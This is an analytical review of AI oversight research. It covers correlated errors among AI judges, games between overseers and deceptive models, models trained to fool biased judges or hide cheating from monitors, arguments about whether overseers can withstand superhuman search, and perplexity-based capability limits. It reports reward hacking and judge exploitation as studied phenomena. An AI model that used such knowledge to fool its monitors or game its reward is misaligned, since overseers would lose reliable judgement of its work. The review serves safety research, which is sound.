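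Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of the higher marks are deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

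They also sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared models from different developers within each band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger collection of models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

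That comparison exaggerates the problem, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key could also produce part of the trend, because accurate models would agree on the true answer and the researchers would count their agreement as a shared mistake. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, so neither shows how often models share mistakes in longer work.

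Newer studies also find that AI judges tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a stronger one among the most accurate, even when they came from different companies. At a correlation of 0.21, two judges that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong about 2.9% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a specialised decision model also tended to share the language models' errors. Choosing an overseer from another company or of another type therefore gives only partial protection against shared errors.

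The Elo formula doesn't account for how similar the overseer and the adversary are. An overseer's rating is based on its results against all the adversaries, so it overstates the overseer's chances against a model with the same blind spots. This matters for nested oversight because a developer would probably build each model in the chain from the one before it, or at least in much the same way.

### Later tests and rival formulas

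Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, proposed a different formula for a smaller version of Mafia. A detective knows who the Mafia player is, and a villager has to decide which of the two to believe. If p is the chance that the Mafia player wins,

log( p / (1 − p) ) = v × (m − d)

where m measures how well the Mafia player deceives, d how well the detective gets the truth across, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the detective is better by one unit, the Mafia player wins 27% of the time against a villager with v = 1 and 12% with v = 2. With v = 0, the villager is guessing and the detective's skill makes no difference. The Elo formula has no such multiplier, so it can't represent an overseer that ignores good evidence.

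In 14,000 games between ten models, larger models had no consistent advantage. As villager, the lightweight Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time. General ability can therefore be a poor guide to how well a particular overseer will do. The upward trend that Engels and colleagues found may still hold, since they used a different game and a trend can have exceptions.

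Tests outside games give mixed evidence about the slopes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used models of three sizes to monitor other models that had learned to exploit loopholes in maths tasks. Larger monitors caught more of the cheating, but stronger cheating models were harder to catch, so both sides improved with ability, as in Mafia. The largest monitor, with 72 billion weights, did little better than one with 14 billion, which could mean that the gains from larger monitors were starting to level off.

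A wider gap in ability sometimes helps the overseer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict what other participants will say. The method resisted deception better as the gap between the weak experts and the stronger model grew, including with a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback. It worked best on science and engineering questions and poorly on general knowledge.

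Wang's main results count against the idea that the ability gap determines how soon training fools a judge, though Wang cites work by Engels and colleagues as pointing towards it. Nearly all the judges in Wang's tests were at least as large as the model being trained. One additional test used a judge less than half the model's size that solved maths problems about as well as the model did. Training fooled this judge no sooner than it fooled a larger judge that was about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the small judge also came from a different model family.

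Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained their debaters instead of just prompting them. A Gemini model learned both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker Gemini model judged the exchange. When training included no critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate and the solver eventually got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. With an even weaker judge, the solver trained without a critic fooled it faster, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

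These benefits depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. The limit prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from giving longer explanations that might have helped the judge. The debaters in the 2025 experiments had never practised against the judge, so their flat line may not hold for models that have.

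## Whether an overseer's concepts must withstand a superhuman adversary

The players in the oversight games were ordinary language models of similar ability. Some researchers expect future systems to be far more capable than any person, but they disagree about how reliable an overseer's concepts would then have to be. Some think the concepts must withstand the strongest search such a system could carry out, while others think much less reliability would be enough.

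### The argument from search

Suppose an AI system proposes plans for a task, and its overseer approves any that look excellent. One plan in a million looks excellent but is harmful. On an easy task, one plan in a thousand really is excellent, so harmful plans make up only 0.1% of what the overseer approves. On a hard task, only one in a billion is excellent, and harmful plans make up 99.9% of approvals. The overseer is equally easy to fool on both tasks, but on the hard one, a system that searches long enough to find one excellent plan will typically come across a thousand harmful plans that look excellent.

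The overseer can therefore be trusted only on tasks that are easier than fooling it. People want more powerful systems because such systems can do harder tasks, where the overseer's errors matter most. This is Goodhart's law again, and it can happen whenever a system searches until it finds something the overseer approves, even if the system isn't hostile.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that help oversee others. Most plans for making a powerful main system safe rely on helper models that score its answers, argue against it or inspect it. If the main system exploits a helper's mistakes, the plan fails. The essay rates how able the main system would be to do this and how strong its incentive would be:

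| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar oversight methods | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then combining many copies | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

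The ratings are subjective, but the reasons for them are clear. When a helper's score is the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper. A system that imitates people gains little by fooling anyone, but its ability levels off at about human level. An auditing tool gives no training signal, though developers create some pressure to fool it if they use its results to decide whether to abandon a training run.

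The essay estimated a 20% chance of solving the problem before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It favoured work on methods that would stay safe even if the helpers remained exploitable, but said these methods needed further development.

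### Whether training could remove the errors

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes a 2018 disagreement between AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected models trained by current methods to keep odd errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough model and enough data.

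The image experiments give each of these views some support. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks also change what people see. The essay presents this as encouraging because it suggests that those networks have learned something close to human categories. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that larger networks and more data would bring classifiers to about the human level, as Christiano's view implies. But it also predicts that this would take about 10^30 operations, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about what is practical.

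Oversight is also harder than classifying pictures. A reader commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that adversarial training needs a description of what the attacker may do and a correct label for each altered case. In the standard image test, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8, and researchers assume the label stays the same. Nobody can state a similar limit for a superhuman system, and the labels would have to come from people, whose judgement may be wrong.

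### Whether the system would look for the errors

Critics of the argument reply that a flaw in a concept does harm only if something steers towards it. Suppose a system designs bridges, and its learned concept of a safe bridge wrongly includes one odd shape. If it adapts designs that have stood up in the past, it may never consider that shape. A system that was trying to defeat its overseer would already be dangerous, and the critics would say that the developers' mistake was to give it that aim.

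Defenders answer that the system can choose the odd shape without any intent to deceive. If it searches for the cheapest bridge that it classifies as safe, and the odd shape needs half as much steel, the search will settle on that shape. Critics accept that this could happen but don't think it is inevitable, because a system can search in many directions and training has rewarded this one for designing bridges, not for finding borderline cases of its own concept. Defenders respond that training discourages only the loopholes the system has already found, and that new ones appear when conditions change.

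So the dispute depends on how the system searches, which researchers can partly observe. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that models learned to exploit a biased judge in six of eight set-ups. The two exceptions support the critics' view that such exploitation is possible but not inevitable, though it was still common enough to be a concern.

The pressure in those experiments came from training, which reinforced whatever the judge scored highly, whether or not the model was trying to exploit the flaw. The critics' reply works better for a finished system choosing its next action than for one still in training. Training shapes a system's aims, so those aims can't protect it from bad training.

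### Reliability on the cases that arise

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith agrees that if an AI system has slightly wrong long-term goals and pursues them as hard as possible, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But he argues that developers don't have to build a system like that. They could aim for one that follows instructions and rejects any opportunity to "go rogue", for example to seize power or resist shutdown.

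Such a system needs rules about actions more than a correct ranking of possible futures. To follow a rule against lying, it only has to check whether a possible action involves a lie. It also only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, meaning those that give it an opportunity to go rogue. Developers can make these rarer by restricting what the system can do. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for real use even though they are vulnerable to adversarial examples that wouldn't fool people.

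This replaces worst-case fidelity with fidelity on the inputs that arise, which is a lower but still demanding standard. Suppose a system receives 10,000 dangerous inputs, and a single failure would be irreversible. For a 99% chance of no failures, its failure rate per input can be at most about one in a million.

The other side can answer that a capable system partly determines which inputs it meets. A system told to make money without breaking the law may search for the most profitable scheme that its concept of law-breaking doesn't cover, which puts the concept under pressure again. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, known as the "nearest unblocked strategy", and adds that a system with strange motives will be harder to predict in new situations. Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability that could help with safety research, and describes relying on the restraint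 of smarter-than-human systems with alien motives as extremely dangerous. The two sides therefore disagree less about superhuman adversaries than it first appears.

### Typical examples and extreme ones

Another reply is that producing good examples of a concept is easier than scoring every possible case correctly. Image generators make convincing faces and, as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes, include the nostrils. Yet a search for the picture that a face classifier scores highest might well produce something that doesn't look like a face. The generator succeeds because it imitates the range of real pictures instead of maximising a score. A system could likewise produce plans that resemble ones people have judged good, without needing a judge that is right about every conceivable plan.

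This protection comes from staying near familiar cases, so it weakens when a task calls for something new. Developers can get better plans from the system by selecting the highest-scoring ones, but the harder they select, the more the judge's errors matter. In the worked example based on Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, choosing among 16 answers achieved 90% of the largest possible gain, and the true score began to fall only after about 150 answers. An imperfect judge can therefore be enough for moderate improvements, but developers who want plans far beyond anything people have produced would probably need a much better one.

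### What counts as a mistake about values

So far, the argument has assumed that the overseer's approvals can be wrong. An overseer who approves a bridge is wrong if it falls, but there may be no outside standard for checking approvals that depend on a concept such as "a good life."

Some researchers nevertheless expect human values to have adversarial examples. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and people's values also formed in a limited range of situations. On this view, human judgement is sound only in a small range of familiar situations, and its failures outside that range are common rather than a few rare bugs. Ineffective charities may be a mild example, if they make donors feel they have helped without helping much.

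The obvious objection is that people's values can't be mistaken about themselves. If someone hears a clever argument and comes to value something strange, it is hard to say by what standard that person is now wrong. There are at least three possible answers:

- The person may have made a factual mistake. Someone choosing between spending on schools and on hospitals may know what matters to them but not what the money would achieve, and a persuader can mislead them about that.
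- The new view may differ from what the person would conclude after plenty of time and honest discussion.
- There may be objective moral facts, and the new view may conflict with them.

Researchers can count factual mistakes in the usual way. Using the person's considered judgement as the standard resembles Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, which compared the answers of people in a hurry with those of people who had unlimited time. But a skilled persuader might also steer the longer reflection. Extra viewing time didn't protect people from Gaziv and colleagues' altered pictures, and some arguments may likewise seem just as good after more thought.

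Unlike a simple classifier, people can defend against an adversary by checking intuition against explicit reasoning and noticing when the two conflict. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, which suggests that human judgement is less brittle than a classifier's. However, intuition and reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction, and a person who notices a conflict may still not know which to trust.

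Researchers could measure part of the problem without an outside standard for which conclusions are correct. They could give people the same arguments in different orders, allow time for reflection, and check whether the people reach the same conclusion. If the order changes the conclusion, a persuader who chooses the order can influence people without changing the content of the arguments. Agreement would prove less, because every order might lead to the same error.

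### Concepts that are too limited

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers overseers whose concepts are too limited to guide a far more intelligent agent. The chapter imagines humans who do what ants want, as the ants themselves understand it, and tells their story in a series of fictional memoirs:

- Some humans do only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never study disease, so they can't help when an epidemic destroys the colonies.
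- Some get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms and release them next to colonies.
- Some may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal.
- Some try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. Their council decides to send a few ants travelling at close to the speed of light.

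The anteater farms are an awkward case for robustness curves. The humans always correctly apply the ants' concept of killing an anteater, so its fidelity is perfect, but the ants would be better off without the humans. Even a perfectly robust concept may not be enough if it leaves out what matters. In the spaceship case, it is doubtful that a right answer exists, because ants that could understand the question would be very different creatures.

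Conitzer thinks it matters a great deal whether objective moral facts exist. If they do, a superintelligent system would be more likely than people to discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. Without them, the system would have no true notion of right and wrong to guide it.

The analogy assumes that the gap in understanding is as wide as that between people and ants. But people have language and can learn a great deal from explanations, so with enough help they might still weigh in. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that intelligence can't go much beyond the human level, but doubts anyone can be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. The chapter also suggests that many alignment researchers implicitly have a smaller gap in mind, and measured curves are more useful for a gap of that size.

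### From measured adversaries to superhuman ones

Nobody can run an experiment with an adversary more capable than every existing system, so any claim about one must be extrapolated from weaker adversaries. An overseer's failures are safer to extrapolate than its successes. Stronger adversaries can use the same methods that fool the overseer today, so its failures will continue unless it improves, but they may also succeed where today's adversaries fail.

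A flat stretch of the curve is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose one kind of attack works on 5% of cases at any strength s. A second, independent kind works with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2(s − 10))), which is close to zero until s approaches 10. Together they give these failure rates:

| Adversary strength | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 52.5% | 98.3% |

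A tester whose strongest adversary has a strength of 6 would see a flat line and no sign of what happens against stronger adversaries. Similarly, in Go, the attacker won almost no games against KataGo with search until it had trained for longer.

A smoothly rising or falling curve can also be misleading, because several formulas may fit the same data but give different predictions outside it. Panfilov and colleagues' two definitions of the capability gap both fit their data but gave opposite forecasts for people trying to break highly capable chatbots.

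Anyone who extends a robustness curve is also assuming that:

- the scale still distinguishes strong adversaries from even stronger ones
- stronger adversaries use the same kinds of attack, only better
- the overseer stays the same or improves at a known rate
- someone can still tell which of the overseer's judgements were wrong

Test scores can stop distinguishing between strong systems. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1. No model can score much above 93% by answering correctly, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. In log-odds, the scale used for the capability gap, 90.2% is 2.22 and 93% is 2.59, so even an adversary of unlimited ability would appear only 0.37 ahead of GPT-4.1 on this test. Panfilov and colleagues used a harder version of the test, but any test with a maximum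 score has this problem.

Knowing which judgements were wrong may be harder still. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the trained model fooled even the gold model used as the reference standard. If no available judge can reliably assess a system's work, nobody can count the overseer's mistakes or use them to extrapolate its error rate to stronger adversaries.

Predicting when an adversary of a given strength will exist also requires extrapolating AI progress, and that trend can break too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

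### Limits on capability and how to measure it

A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability would reduce the need for long extrapolations. If developers advanced in small steps and tested their overseers after each one, each forecast would only need to cover the next step.

OpenAI proposed such limits on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It presents them as a way to keep people in control while AI continues to improve. The limits would apply to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would change over time. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism has some force, since how strict a threshold is depends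 on what developers must demonstrate to pass it.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

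*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a limit were 0.1 below the current loss, developers would reach it in four and a half years at the old rate and in less than eight months at the new one.

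Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

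That omission can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. It also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or to spend the time finding better training methods. The omission matters for adversary strength too, since GPT-Red had the same pretraining as GPT-5.5 but was better at breaking other models.

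*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki had already named: comparing laboratories, connecting perplexity to practical tests, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low perplexity can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover add that developers could game the measure. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They conclude that a simple perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing AI development.

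A capability limit is a vertical line on a robustness curve. It caps the overseer's failure rate only if models with the same capability score are about equally good at fooling the overseer and models with lower scores are no better. Amateurs can beat the attacker that beat KataGo, so it would fall under almost any limit on general Go ability. OpenAI's proposal compares AI with people, so the scale would have to cover people too, but perplexity doesn't measure how well a person can judge a model's work. Developers who wanted to stay under the limit would have a reason to look for capable models that score low, so the capability measure would also have to withstand adversarial pressure.

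Limiting the overseer's failure rate directly would avoid some of these problems. Developers could train an attacker from each new model, test it against the overseer, and stop if it succeeded too often. This would fit OpenAI's requirement to demonstrate safeguards and wouldn't need a general scale of ability. But it would need people who can recognise the overseer's mistakes, and a better-trained attacker might still find more.
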